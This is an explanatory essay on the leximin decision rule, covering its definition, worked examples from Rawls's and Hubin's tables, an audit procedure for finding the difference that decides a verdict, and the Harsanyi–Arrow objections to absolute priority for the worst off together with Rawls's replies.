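# When leximin lets a small difference between bad outcomes decide

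## Choosing by the worst outcome: maximin and leximin

Leximin is a rule for choosing between options when the chooser knows what each option might lead to but has no probabilities for those outcomes. It belongs to decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, but political philosophers and welfare economists also use it as a standard for dividing benefits fairly. A person who follows leximin prefers the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. If the worst outcomes are equally bad, the person compares the second-worst, then the third-worst, and so on. The name is short for "lexicographic maximin", because the first difference decides between two options, just as the first differing letter decides the order of two words in a dictionary.

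### Decision tables and missing probabilities

Decision theorists usually set out a choice as a table. Each row is an option, each column is a state of the world (a way things might be that the chooser does not control), and each cell holds the outcome of that option in that state. In his textbook *An Introduction to Decision Theory*, Peterson bases his first table on Christopher Columbus's choice on the Canary Islands in September 1492. Columbus estimated that the East Indies were 2,300 miles to the west. The distance is about 12,200 miles, and no ship of the time could have carried enough provisions for that voyage.

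| | His geography is right | There is some other land to the west | There is no land to the west |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sail west | Rich and famous | Famous but not rich | Dead |
| Stay | Status quo | Status quo | Status quo |

The middle column turned out to be the true one, but Columbus could not have known that when he chose. Whether he chose rationally therefore depends on every cell, including the one in which he dies.

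What he could reasonably do with the table depends on whether he had probabilities for the columns. Peterson separates decisions under risk, where the chooser knows the probabilities, from decisions under ignorance, where they are unknown or do not exist. Many authors call the second kind decisions under "uncertainty". His example of ignorance is Louis Washkansky, a man dying of heart disease who in 1967 agreed to become the first human to receive another human's heart. The surgeon had tried the method only on animals, so nobody could put a meaningful figure on its chances. Today the same choice is one under risk. In Peterson's figures, 71.2% of transplant patients live for 14.8 years on average, 7.1% die shortly after the operation, and two groups fall in between. Multiplying each length of survival by its probability and adding the results gives the operation an expected value of about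 11 years, against 1.5 years for patients who decline. Comparing expected values is the most common method for decisions under risk, but Washkansky could not use it because he had no probabilities.

### Maximin on Rawls's table

Maximin, one of the simplest rules for such cases, chooses the row whose worst outcome is best. If Columbus had followed it, he would have stayed on the Canary Islands, because the worst outcome of sailing on was death, and the status quo was better than that.

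In *A Theory of Justice*, the philosopher Rawls (1971) gives a numerical example with three possible decisions and three possible circumstances. The entries are gains and losses in hundreds of dollars, measured from the chooser's starting point. The chooser has no opponent, and the decision does not affect the circumstances.

| | c1 | c2 | c3 | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | −7 | 8 | 12 | −7 |
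| d2 | −8 | 7 | 14 | −8 |
| d3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 5 |

The maximin choice is d3. (A digital copy of the revised edition has −5 in the first cell of d3, but this is a misprint. Rawls says the worst d3 can bring is a gain of five hundred dollars, and Hubin's *Minimizing Maximin* (1980) reprints the cell as 5.) In circumstance c3, the chooser gets $800 from d3 but would have got $1,400 from d2. Maximin compares rows only by their lowest entries, so this $600 difference doesn't affect the choice.

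Hubin points out that a follower of maximin chooses exactly as if they assumed that the world will turn out as badly as it can, given their choice. The opposite assumption yields maximax, the rule of going for the highest possible payoff, which leads to d2. A third approach, the principle of insufficient reason, treats all the states as equally likely. On Rawls's numbers, the average payoff is then about $630 for d3 and about $430 for each of the others, so averaging and maximin agree, and caution does not lower the average payoff in this example. Rawls defended maximin only for situations with special features, including grave risk, and not for decisions under ignorance in general.

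### Why maximin needs a tie-break

Take two options and two states. The first option yields 0 or 5, and the second yields 0 or 10:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First option | 0 | 5 |
| Second option | 0 | 10 |

The worst outcome is 0 in both rows, so maximin ranks the two options as equally good. But the second is never worse than the first and is better in one state, so decision theorists say it dominates the first. Choosing it requires no willingness to take risks and no view about probabilities.

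If Washkansky refused the operation, he would die soon whether or not the surgeon's method worked, but if he accepted, he would die soon only if the method failed. Peterson uses the case to introduce dominance, and maximin gives no guidance in it, because the worst outcome of either option is an early death. A rule meant to protect people from bad outcomes therefore gives him no reason to take his only chance of avoiding one. Such ties are common, because they arise whenever every option could lead to an equally bad disaster.

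In *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, the economist Maskin (1979) lists admissibility among the conditions one might impose on a rule. An admissible rule never leads to a dominated option. Maximin fails this condition, so it needs a way of breaking ties, but admissibility alone does not determine which one. Picking the tied option with the higher average, for instance, would also avoid every dominated option. Hubin asks what argument could be given for turning to the second-worst outcome in particular.

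### The definition of leximin

Going on to the second-worst outcome is what leximin adds. Write out each option's outcomes from worst to best, ignoring which state each came from. An outcome's place in this list is its rank, so that rank 1 is the worst. For an option a with n possible outcomes, the sorted list is

a₁ ≤ a₂ ≤ … ≤ aₙ

and likewise for an option b. Then a is better than b under leximin if there is some rank k at which aₖ > bₖ, while aⱼ = bⱼ at every rank j below k. If the lists agree at all ranks, the options are equally good. The computer scientist Endriss (2010), in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*, states the definition in this form. Maskin's name for the rule is the lexicographic maximin, and Hubin's is the generalized maximin strategy.

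In an exercise in the University of Washington's *Reading Assignment 2*, students rank three acts by maximin and by leximin. The acts' payoffs over three states are (2, 2, 1), (2, 1, 1) and (0, 3, 4). The third act comes last under both rules because its worst payoff is 0. The first two tie under maximin because each has a worst payoff of 1. Sorted from worst to best, their payoffs are (1, 2, 2) and (1, 1, 2), so leximin ranks the first act higher because its second-worst payoff is 2 rather than 1. Leximin therefore ranks the acts in the order the exercise lists them, although the third has the highest average payoff.

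In that exercise the first act dominates the second, so any sensible tie-break would have given the same answer. Leximin also settles ties where neither option dominates. Suppose one option yields (4, 2, 4) over three states and another yields (5, 3, 2). The second is better in the first two states and worse in the third. Sorted from worst to best, the options become (2, 4, 4) and (2, 3, 5). Their worst outcomes are equal, so leximin compares their second-worst outcomes and prefers the first option, because 4 is greater than 3. Leximin compares these outcomes even though they occur in different states. The second option yields its 3 in state 2, where the first yields only 2.

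Leximin satisfies the principle of dominance, which maximin violates. If one option is at least as good as another in every state and better in some, its sorted list is at least as high at every rank and higher at some rank, so leximin ranks it above the other.

A leximin ranking cannot always be reduced to a score, as a ranking by average or minimum can. Endriss notes that when outcomes can take any numerical value, no function assigns each list a single number so that the better list always gets the higher number. An analyst can report that one option beats another, and at which rank, but cannot report a "leximin value" for each option.

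### States of the world and people in a society

So far the columns of the table have been possible states facing one chooser, but they can also be people. Each row is then a policy or a social arrangement, and each cell is what one person gets under it. Leximin becomes a rule of fairness that selects the arrangements in which the worst-off person is as well off as possible, then, among those, the ones in which the second worst-off person is as well off as possible, and so on.

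Rawls made the rule famous with his difference principle, which holds that social and economic inequalities should work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. He also formulated an extended version, the lexical difference principle, for changes that benefit others without affecting the least advantaged. This version applies leximin to representative members of a society, from the worst off to the best off. Rawls expected that real societies would hardly ever need the extension and worked with the simpler form.

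The two uses are formally the same. Maskin proves his results about leximin for a single chooser by treating each state of the world as if it were a person and applying a theorem about societies. Rawls also connected them. In his thought experiment of the original position, people choose the principles of their society without knowing what place in it they will occupy. For them, deciding how to treat the worst-off person is much like deciding how to guard against turning out to be that person. Rawls found it helpful to think of his principles as the maximin solution to the problem of social justice.

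Rawls nevertheless refused to call the difference principle "maximin", because he thought the name would suggest that his case for it rested on extreme risk aversion. A few years later, in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) called the standard of fairness and the rule for choice under uncertainty "two very different things" and set out to argue for the standard without relying on the rule.

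He was right to keep the two uses apart, because the columns stand for different things. When the columns are people, every outcome in the row happens to somebody, and the person at the bottom can complain of having been left there so that others could have more. When the columns are states, only one outcome happens, and all the possible outcomes are for the same chooser. Nobody is left at the bottom to complain, but there is a chance, of unknown size, that things go badly for the chooser. A case for leximin here therefore has to be a case for caution. Caution does not support the difference principle in a society whose members already know what each of them will get. The two uses also require different information. One chooser only has to compare outcomes for herself, while a society has to judge whether one person is worse off than another. Rawls proposed to do this with an index of primary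 goods, roughly the rights, opportunities, income and wealth that people need whatever their aims.

### Only the order counts

In both uses, leximin depends only on the order of the outcomes. To apply it, one must be able to say which of two outcomes is worse, but not by how much. Rawls's table, for example, contains eight different amounts. Replacing the lowest with 1, the next with 2, and so on up to 8 gives the rows (2, 6, 7) for d1, (1, 5, 8) for d2 and (3, 4, 6) for d3. This keeps the order but changes some of the distances between the amounts. Under maximin and leximin, d3 is still the choice, but its average falls from the highest of the three to the lowest.

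This makes leximin attractive to someone deciding under ignorance. A person who cannot say how likely a disaster is may also be unable to say how many times worse it is than a setback, and leximin can be applied without either figure. Endriss gives a similar example for societies. Suppose we must compare two distributions of gross income, and all we know about the tax schedule is that a higher gross income always leaves a higher net income. A rule that depends only on order ranks the two distributions the same way whatever the schedule is.

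Maskin derives leximin from this feature and a few other conditions. Suppose that a rule depends only on the order of outcomes. Suppose also that it ranks options consistently, never leads to a dominated option, ignores how the states are labelled, and disregards any state in which all the options turn out alike. If there are enough distinct levels of outcome, the rule must be either leximin or its mirror image, which compares the best outcomes first. Adding the condition that the rule not always follow the best possible outcome leaves only leximin. This gives a kind of answer to Hubin's question about the tie-break, but someone who thinks that the size of a gap matters will reject the condition about order.

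The options (4, 2, 4) and (5, 3, 2) show why a critic might object to leximin. If we raise the 5 to 5,000 and lower each 4 to 3.001, the options sorted from worst to best outcome are (2, 3.001, 3.001) and (2, 3, 5,000). Leximin still chooses the first option, because its second-worst outcome is better by 0.001.

Under leximin, a negligible improvement in a bad outcome outweighs any loss among better outcomes, however large. The objection is that this seems unreasonable.

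Rawls raised this objection himself, and the economist John Harsanyi later pressed it against him. Most of the argument since has been about societies, but the objection also applies to a single chooser because the comparison of sorted lists is the same. Rawls described the difficulty for his principle of justice as analogous to a familiar one for maximin. Replies to the objection carry over less easily. A reply that appeals to what the worst-off person can claim from others, or to how economies tend to work, does not settle whether a single chooser facing unknown odds should let the thousandth decide.

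## Working out a leximin verdict and finding the difference that decides it

A leximin verdict names the winning option but does not show whether it won by a thousandth or by a wide margin. Anyone who applies the rule, or who has to judge a recommendation based on it, can find out from the table of outcomes:

1. List each option's outcomes from worst to best.
2. Find the first rank where the two lists differ. The option with the better outcome there wins.
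3. Write down the size of the gap at that rank. This is the deciding difference.
4. Go through the remaining ranks and write down every gap in favour of the losing option. Together these gaps make up the forgone gain.
5. Compare the deciding difference with the forgone gain.

Leximin is complete after step 2, and the remaining steps only check the verdict. With more than two options, you first find the winner and then repeat the steps for each rejected option, because each may have lost at a different rank.

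The analyst also has to fix the list of states first, because leximin counts how many states give each outcome. Suppose a street trader can sell ice cream, which earns 0 if it rains and 10 if it stays dry, or umbrellas, which earn 8 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. The sorted lists are (0, 10) and (0, 8), so ice cream wins. If the analyst splits rain into light rain and heavy rain, with the same earnings in both, the lists become (0, 0, 10) and (0, 8, 8). Umbrellas now win by 8 at rank 2, although only the description of the weather has changed. Maximin gives a tie under both descriptions.

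### Hubin's table

Hubin built the following table to ask how Rawls could justify his rule, but it is also good for practising the procedure because the numbers are small and each row is already in order. Row d3 is the maximin choice from Rawls's own table.

| | c1 | c2 | c3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 6.3 |
| d4 | 4 | 22 | 36 | 20.7 |
| d5 | 5 | 5 | 36 | 15.3 |

Both d3 and d5 have 5 at rank 1. At rank 2, d3 has 6 and d5 has 5, so d3 wins by one unit. By choosing d3, the chooser forgoes 28 units at rank 3, where d5 has 36 and d3 has 8. The comparison of d3 with d4 is decided at rank 1, where d3 has 5 and d4 has 4. Again d3 wins by one unit, and the chooser forgoes 16 units at rank 2 and 28 at rank 3.

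| Comparison | Deciding rank | Deciding difference | Forgone gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| d3 beats d5 | 2 | 1 | 28 at rank 3 |
| d3 beats d4 | 1 | 1 | 16 at rank 2 and 28 at rank 3 |
| d5 beats d4 | 1 | 1 | 17 at rank 2 |

Leximin therefore ranks d3 first, d5 second and d4 last, the reverse of their order by average. A difference of one unit decides each of the three comparisons.

Many leximin verdicts are much less lopsided than this. In an example from Moulin's *Cardinal Welfarism*, five people in a shared office choose one music programme. A programme that pleases two of them gives satisfaction levels of (0, 1, 1, 6, 10), and another that pleases three gives (0, 1, 3, 6, 6). The lists are the same at ranks 1 and 2, and the second programme wins because it is higher by 2 at rank 3. Its only loss is 4 at rank 5. Someone who cares about total satisfaction might disagree, since the total falls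 from 18 to 16, but few people would call the verdict absurd.

An analyst who knows only the order of the outcomes can apply leximin and report the deciding rank, but needs at least a rough idea of how large the gaps are to judge whether the verdict is reasonable.

### The unlimited exchange rate

Leximin ranks d3 above d5 whatever number replaces the 36 in d5. If the number is 5 or more, even a million, the sorted list for d5 still begins with 5 and 5, and d3 wins by one unit at rank 2. If it is less than 5, d3 wins at rank 1.

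In general, if option x beats option y under leximin and k is the deciding rank, then x still beats y after any increases in y's outcomes at ranks above k.

This holds because the outcomes we raised were already at least as good as yₖ, so y's k worst outcomes are the same as before. The two lists still agree at every rank below k, and xₖ is still greater than yₖ, so the comparison stops at rank k with the same result. The proof requires only that xₖ − yₖ be positive, so however small that difference is, no forgone gain is large enough to make up for it.

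Maximin has the same fault at rank 1. However much we raise the 22 and the 36 in d4, both rules still rank d3 above d4, because d3's worst outcome is better by one unit. But maximin ranks d3 and d5 as equal, so a person who follows it may choose d5 for its chance of 36. Leximin has the fault at every rank except the last, because there is no later rank at which a larger gain could be lost.

When there are many ranks, the forgone gain can be very large. *Leximax Approximations and Representative Cohort Selection* (Henzinger, Peale and colleagues, 2022) studies how to choose a committee or consumer panel that represents many groups. ("Leximax" here means leximin.) It points out that a panel giving every group a utility of 0.01 beats a panel giving one group 0 and all the others 1. With a hundred groups, the deciding difference is 0.01, and 99 groups each forgo 0.99.

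The worse outcome in a list also doesn't have to be much worse than the better one. Between (5.01, 5.02) and (5, 1,000), the first list wins by 0.01 at rank 1, although its two outcomes are almost the same. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, count this among the implausible features of leximin as applied to populations: tiny benefits to the worse off can win against astronomical benefits to people who are only slightly better off.

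Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne, in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, state the complaint as a condition they call Minimal Aggregation. It requires that a loss to one person, combined with gains to everyone else, make things better if the loss is small enough and the gains are large enough. The condition is very weak because it doesn't say how small or how large. Leximin and maximin both fail it because no loss is small enough when the person who loses is already the worst off.

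### The jump

We can write d3 as (5, 5 + t, 8), where t can vary and t = 1 gives the original row. We still compare it with d5 = (5, 5, 36).

| t | Outcomes of d3 | Leximin verdict | Deciding difference | Maximin verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 6, 8 | d3 | 1 at rank 2 | Tie |
| 0.001 | 5, 5.001, 8 | d3 | 0.001 at rank 2 | Tie |
| 0 | 5, 5, 8 | d5 | 28 at rank 3 | Tie |

d3 wins for every positive t. At t = 0, the options tie at rank 2, so the comparison moves to rank 3, where d5 wins by 28. The two options are not equally good at any value of t.

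Suppose again that x beats y at rank k, and that y is better at the first later rank where they differ. If we lower xₖ towards yₖ and change nothing else, x still wins until xₖ equals yₖ, and then y wins.

Lowering xₖ no further than yₖ keeps x's list in order, because xₖ₋₁ equals yₖ₋₁, which is no greater than yₖ. While xₖ is above yₖ, the lists first differ at rank k, where x is better. When xₖ equals yₖ, they first differ at a later rank, where y is better by assumption.

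A verdict under maximin cannot reverse in this way. If none of an option's outcomes changes by more than some amount, its worst outcome does not either. So as the outcomes change gradually, a preference under maximin can reverse only by passing through a tie. For example, suppose the 5 in d3 falls gradually until it is below 4. Under maximin, d3 is better than d4 until its worst outcome reaches 4, the two are then equally good, and d4 is better after that. Under leximin, d4 is better as soon as the worst outcomes are equal, because it is ahead by 16 at rank 2.

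Economists say that maximin is continuous and leximin is not. Moulin calls an ordering continuous if, for every list u, the set of lists at least as good as u and the set of lists no better than u both contain their boundaries. The lists (5, 5 + t, 8) with positive t are all better than (5, 5, 36), and they approach (5, 5, 8) as t shrinks to zero. But (5, 5, 8) is worse than (5, 5, 36), so leximin is not continuous.

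A rule can have either fault without the other. Maximin has the unlimited exchange rate at rank 1, but it has no jump. A rule that compares averages and uses the worst outcome only to break ties does have a jump, because an option with a slightly higher average can lose outright when that lead disappears. But a large enough gain at any rank makes up for a loss at any other, so its exchange rate is limited. Its jump is also fairly harmless, because the averages were almost equal before the reversal. A jump under leximin can do much more harm, because the exchange rate puts no limit on the gain the chooser was forgoing just before the verdict reversed.

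### Why no single score can reproduce leximin

The jump helps explain why leximin cannot always be reduced to a score. A score that changes smoothly cannot work, because the score of (5, 5 + t, 8) would have to be above the score of d5 for every positive t and below it at t = 0. A score could include a sudden drop, but leximin requires one at every possible level of the worst outcome, and there are too many levels for any score to do this.

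Suppose outcomes can take any numerical value, and each list gets a single number as its score, with better lists scoring higher. For each number r, the list (r, r + 2) is better than (r, r + 1), so there is a gap between their scores. For any larger number s, both of the corresponding lists beat both of r's lists at rank 1, so the gap for s lies entirely above the gap for r. No two gaps therefore overlap, and each contains at least one fraction, that is, a ratio of two whole numbers. This would require at least as many fractions as real numbers, but Georg Cantor proved that there are more real numbers than fractions, so no such score exists. As Tarsney and Thomas note, one can still represent leximin by adding up individual contributions, provided that each contribution is a list of numbers rather than a single number.

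The difficulty disappears when outcomes come in fixed steps within a known range. In Hubin's table, writing each outcome with two digits and joining the digits of each row turns d3 into 050608, d5 into 050536 and d4 into 042236. As ordinary numbers, these are 50,608, 50,536 and 42,236, which is the order leximin gives. The method works for any table of three states in which every outcome is a whole number from 0 to 99. *Leximin Approximation* (Hartman, Hassidim and colleagues, 2023) credits Ronald Yager with the general idea of weighting outcomes by rank when there is a smallest possible difference between any two of them. The range matters too, because an outcome of 100 would carry into the neighbouring pair of digits.

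### Leximin as a limit of rank-weighted sums

Joining the digits is the same as multiplying the worst outcome by 10,000, the middle one by 100 and the best one by 1, then adding the results. Dividing these weights by 10,000 gives 1, 1/100 and 1/10,000 and leaves the order unchanged. Endriss describes the general method of multiplying the outcome at rank 1 by 1, the outcome at rank 2 by w, the outcome at rank 3 by w², and so on, where w is a positive number, and adding the results. As w shrinks towards zero, the ranking by these sums approaches leximin. Hubin's options behave as follows.

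| w | d3 | d4 | d5 | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 62 | 46 | d4, d5, d3 |
| 1/2 | 10 | 24 | 16.5 | d4, d5, d3 |
| 1/20 | 5.320 | 5.190 | 5.340 | d5, d3, d4 |
| 1/30 | 5.209 | 4.773 | 5.207 | d3, d5, d4 |

With w = 1, the sum is the plain total, so the ranking is the same as the ranking by average. With w = 1/30, it is the leximin ranking. As w falls from 1 to 1/30, the ranking last changes at 1/28, because the sum for d3 exceeds the sum for d5 by w − 28w², which is positive only when w is below 1/28. The coefficient of w is the deciding difference, 1, and the 28 is the forgone gain from the audit.

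A similar calculation covers every pair. Let δ be the deciding difference, at rank k, and let G be the total gain forgone at later ranks. If w is below both 1 and δ/G, the leximin winner has the larger weighted sum. Dividing the difference between the two sums by the weight at rank k leaves the deciding difference at its full value and multiplies each unit of the forgone gain by at most w. The result is at least δ − wG, which is positive when w is below δ/G.

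So for any given pair there is a w small enough to produce the leximin verdict, but no w is small enough for all pairs. If the best outcome of d5 were 1,008, the forgone gain would be 1,000, and w would have to be below 1/1,000. Under any fixed w, a large enough gain at one rank makes up for a loss at the rank below it. With w = 1/30, a gain of 30 units makes up for a loss of one. One could adopt such weights as a rule in place of leximin.

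Moulin obtains leximin as the limit of a different family of sums. He takes outcomes that are all positive, replaces each outcome u with −1/u^q, adds up the results and lets q grow. On Hubin's table this approaches leximin quickly, with d4 the best option when q = 2 and d3 the best when q = 3.

When the columns are states of the world, we can also work out which probabilities would support the verdict. Hubin's d3 and d5 differ only in c2, where d3 is better by 1, and in c3, where d5 is better by 28. Someone who compares expected values will therefore prefer d3 only if they think c2 is more than 28 times as likely as c3. To prefer d3 to d4, they must think the probability of c1 is greater than 16 times the probability of c2 plus 28 times the probability of c3. The larger the forgone gains, the higher these ratios must be, but leximin's verdict is the same however large the gains are.

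Kambhampati (2026), in *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms*, turns this into a theorem. Suppose the chooser has finitely many options and may also pick among them at random. Then a choice is best under leximin exactly when it is best for someone who rules out no state but treats each state as infinitely more likely than any state in which that choice does better. For d3, such a person compares the options in c1 first, then uses c2 to break ties, and c3 to break any that remain. Kambhampati also shows that, for any single comparison, ordinary probabilities give the same result as infinite odds if they favour the worse states strongly enough. Someone who adopts leximin because they have no probabilities will therefore choose as if they had very extreme ones.

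### Signs of trouble in a real table

A small deciding difference is the most obvious warning, but how small it is depends on more than the number. Hartman and colleagues compare the lists (2, 20, 30) and (1, 40, 60). Leximin ranks the first higher because it is one unit better at rank 1, the same margin as in Hubin's table. That unit doubles the worst outcome here, but raises it by only a quarter in the comparison of d3 with d4. What the numbers measure also matters. Going from one to two days of food could matter more than any difference at the higher ranks, while one point on a questionnaire may be less than the questionnaire can measure.

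The next step is to look for a large forgone gain. Dividing the deciding difference by that gain gives a rough measure of how lopsided the verdict is. The ratio is 2 to 4 in Moulin's office, 1 to 28 for d3 against d5, 1 to 44 for d3 against d4, and about 1 to 9,800 for the two panels with a hundred groups. This measure treats units at different ranks as comparable, which may be wrong, so it should prompt a closer look but not settle the matter.

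The last step is to change each entry, one at a time, by as much as it could plausibly be wrong and see whether the verdict flips. In the comparison of d3 with d5, lowering the 6 to 5 gives the win to d5, but so does lowering the 5 in d3 to just 4.99, because d5 then wins at rank 1. A verdict reached at rank 2 depends on an exact tie at rank 1, so the smallest error there can overturn it. The tie is secure if the worst outcome is the same event under both options, as Washkansky's early death was, but not if two separate estimates happen to round to the same figure.

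Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Lexicographically Fair Learning*, ran into this problem when they applied leximin to predictive models. They wanted to make a model's error rate as low as possible for the demographic group with the highest error, then for the group with the second-highest, and so on. They give an example with three groups and two models. One model has error rates of 50%, 50% and 0%. The other has rates of very slightly more than 50%, 0% and 50%. One can also pick between the models at random for each prediction.

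The exact solution is to use only the first model, since any use of the other pushes the highest error above 50%. But suppose an analyst slightly overestimates the lowest achievable highest error, and so accepts one just over 50%. An equal mix of the two models may then qualify, with error rates of just over 50%, 25% and 25%. The second-highest error has fallen from 50% to 25%, and the lowest has risen from 0% to 25%. An arbitrarily small overestimate can cause this change. Analysts cannot avoid small mistakes, because they have to estimate error rates from samples. Diana and colleagues therefore conclude that the exact solution for a sample can differ arbitrarily from the exact solution for the population it came from.

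## Judging whether a tiny difference should decide: Harsanyi's objection and Rawls's replies

Rawls stated the difficulty in section 26 of *A Theory of Justice*. The difference principle permits the most extreme inequalities if they are necessary to raise the prospects of the worst off even slightly, and forbids similar inequalities if they lower those prospects even slightly. He thought it seemed extraordinary that the justice of a billion-dollar gain for the better placed should depend on whether the worst off gain or lose a penny.

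For the matching difficulty with maximin as a rule of choice, he gave a sequence of tables, one for each whole number n:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First row | 0 | n |
| Second row | 1/n | 1 |

When n is 1, the second row dominates. For every larger n, the second row is better by 1/n in state 1 and worse by n − 1 in state 2. Maximin and leximin choose the second row for every n because its worst outcome is better than the first row's.

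| n | Deciding difference | Forgone gain | Gain forgone per unit of deciding difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 9 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 999 | 999,000 |

As with Hubin's options, the last column gives the odds needed for expected value to justify the choice. With n = 10, state 1 would have to be more than 90 times as likely as state 2.

Rawls granted that the second row may be a reasonable choice for some smallish n, but he thought that at some larger n it becomes irrational not to choose the first. He did not say where that point lies, and one person might put it at 5 and another at 5,000. The rule selects the second row for every n, so if the right choice changes at some point, the rule is wrong from there on.

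### Harsanyi's cases

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, began with a New Yorker who has two job offers. One is tedious and badly paid, but in New York. The other is interesting and well paid, but it is in Chicago and starts the next day, so taking it means catching a plane that might crash. Because dying in a crash is worse than having a poor job, a follower of maximin must stay in New York, however good the Chicago job is and however unlikely a crash. By the same reasoning, Harsanyi added, nobody could ever cross a street or drive over a bridge.

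Harsanyi called this a failure of continuity, because the person's behaviour depends wholly on an unlikely event, however little probability they give it. Moulin's continuity, which maximin satisfies, is a different condition that concerns gradual changes in the outcomes. In Harsanyi's case the outcomes stay fixed while the probability of a crash shrinks. The verdict is the same whether that probability is one in a thousand or one in a billion, and it changes only when a crash becomes impossible.

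In Harsanyi's job example, the deciding difference, between death and a poor job, is large, and only the probability of death is small. Someone who can judge that a crash is very unlikely has some idea of the probabilities, and so does not need a rule for choosing without them. A defender of leximin can agree with Harsanyi about the jobs and still use the rule where probabilities are missing. That defence doesn't help with Rawls's tables, which contain no probabilities.

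Harsanyi's other cases concern absolute priority for the worst off. In one, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients who are critically ill with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy. The other has terminal cancer, and the drug would give him several more months. Harsanyi thought the difference principle would give the drug to the cancer patient, as the less fortunate of the two, whereas common sense would give it to the patient it could restore to health.

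This example is weaker than it looks. Whoever goes without the drug presumably dies of pneumonia. If that death is equally bad for either patient, the worst outcomes are equal, and leximin compares the second-worst, which are a return to normal health and a few months with cancer. It therefore gives the drug to the otherwise healthy patient, as Harsanyi wanted. Leximin favors the cancer patient only if we identify the worst-off patient before treatment, or if we compare whole lives and suppose that the cancer patient's would be the worse one if it ended now. Even then, the several months of life that the cancer patient gains are not a negligible benefit.

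His next case fits the objection better. A society of two people has met both people's material needs and has leftover resources that it cannot divide. It can teach higher mathematics to one person, who has exceptional talent and a consuming interest in the subject, or give remedial training to the other, who has a severe cognitive disability. Harsanyi stipulated that the training would achieve only trivial improvements, such as learning to tie shoelaces, and some minor satisfaction. If the disabled person is worse off either way, leximin chooses the training because of that small improvement and forgoes the gain from the mathematical education.

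In the last case, an extremely expensive treatment would very slightly improve the condition of one disabled person in a large society, which could pay for it only by denying some of its most brilliant members any higher education. The difference principle requires the society to buy the treatment, no matter how many people would miss out on higher education or how much they want it.

Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, had already described medical procedures that keep people barely alive, with little satisfaction, at a cost that reduces everyone else to poverty. Maximin would apparently require them, as long as the others do not become worse off than the patients. Arrow also explained that such cases have a systematic cause. Someone whose physical or psychological limitations allow little pleasure from anything may be the worst off for that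 very reason. Under maximin, policy then has to centre on a person whom extra resources help very little.

A follower of Rawls could object that these examples measure the wrong thing, because Rawls compared people by their primary goods, such as income and opportunities, and not by their health or happiness. Arrow answered with the example of a person with haemophilia who needs about $4,000 of treatment a year to be nearly as safe from bleeding as other people. If an index of primary goods counts him as equally well off when his income is equal, it leaves out his illness. If the index includes health, someone has to decide how to weigh health against money. The penny case avoids this dispute because its outcomes are already stated in money.

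### Whether such cases can arise

Rawls's first reply was that the difference principle is not meant for such abstract possibilities. Nobody can hand out arbitrary amounts of wealth to given individuals. A just society also guarantees equal liberties and fair equality of opportunity, which he thought would keep the extreme cases from arising. Higher pay would serve only to cover the costs of training or to meet the needs of organisations, and it would benefit everyone. As more people became educated, competition for the best positions would reduce the gaps.

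Rawls saw nothing wrong with resting a principle of justice on general facts about economics and psychology. Utilitarians do the same when critics say their theory could justify slavery. They answer that, in society as it is, slavery does not produce more happiness.

Arrow thought Rawls had the facts wrong. A government can cut income tax for the rich and welfare payments at the same time, which helps the well-off at the expense of the poor. Even with perfect equality of opportunity, inheritance and chance would leave some people richer than others, and their interests would sometimes conflict. This shows that conflicts occur, but not that one side ever has a tiny amount at stake while the other has a huge amount.

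Arrow's remarks on taxation suggest how lopsided conflicts can arise. He noted that a higher tax on the more productive raises more money for the worst off only up to a point, beyond which people work so much less that revenue falls. Suppose there is one high earner for every ten people who cannot work, and the government divides the earner's tax equally among the ten. The earner makes 4,000 × (1 − t) before tax, where t is the tax rate.

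| Tax rate | Each non-worker receives | The earner keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 1,000 |
| 49.9% | 99.9996 | 1,004.004 |
| 49% | 99.96 | 1,040.40 |
| 40% | 96 | 1,440 |

Leximin selects a tax rate of 50% because that rate is best for the non-workers. Lowering it to 49% would cost each of them 0.04 and give the earner 40.40, about a thousand times as much. Lowering it to 49.9% would cost each of them 0.0004 and give the earner about 4, ten thousand times as much. The ratio grows without limit as the rate approaches 50%, because revenue hardly changes near its peak while the earner's income keeps changing steadily. This case is much milder than Rawls's billion dollars, since the amounts shrink too and ten people bear the loss, but it shows that an ordinary tax can produce extreme ratios.

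Rawls's reply is also hard to reconcile with an argument he gave two pages later. He said there that the factual assumptions utilitarians rely on might be doubtful, and that people would do better to build their ideals directly into their principles. By that standard, someone who believes that a penny should not outweigh a billion dollars should want a principle that rules this out, rather than count on the economy to keep the choice from arising.

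Arrow thought that maximin and adding up utilities differ little in practice, and that maximin would have unacceptable consequences if they really did differ. Harsanyi agreed with the second claim but thought that the two do differ in some important cases. Arrow's position gives maximin little support, since he finds it acceptable only where a rule without absolute priority would do about as well.

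Rawls had also warned against relying on counterexamples, since every theory is probably wrong somewhere and we should look for the best approximation overall. Harsanyi answered that his examples challenged the theory's most basic principle, and that anyone comparing two theories has to look at the cases where they disagree. He still thought maximin useful as an approximation in studies of income distribution and taxation, because an economist can apply it without comparing people's utilities in detail. On that view, an analyst may use the rule but should check whether each verdict lets a small difference outweigh a much larger one.

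### Whether the rule is only for large institutions

In 1974 Rawls replied to the cases Harsanyi had written up the year before. He said maximin was not meant to settle how a doctor should treat patients or how a university should treat its students. "Maximin is a macro not a micro principle," he wrote, in a passage Harsanyi quotes in a postscript.

Harsanyi called this defense "singularly inept" and scaled his examples up to a whole country. A country has to decide whether its medical staff and supplies should go first to the patients who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill, a decision that may affect several hundred thousand people. It has to make a similar decision about spending on several hundred thousand gifted students and as many students with severe disabilities. Harsanyi asked whether Rawls believed that different moral principles applied above some number of people,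 and what could possibly determine that number.

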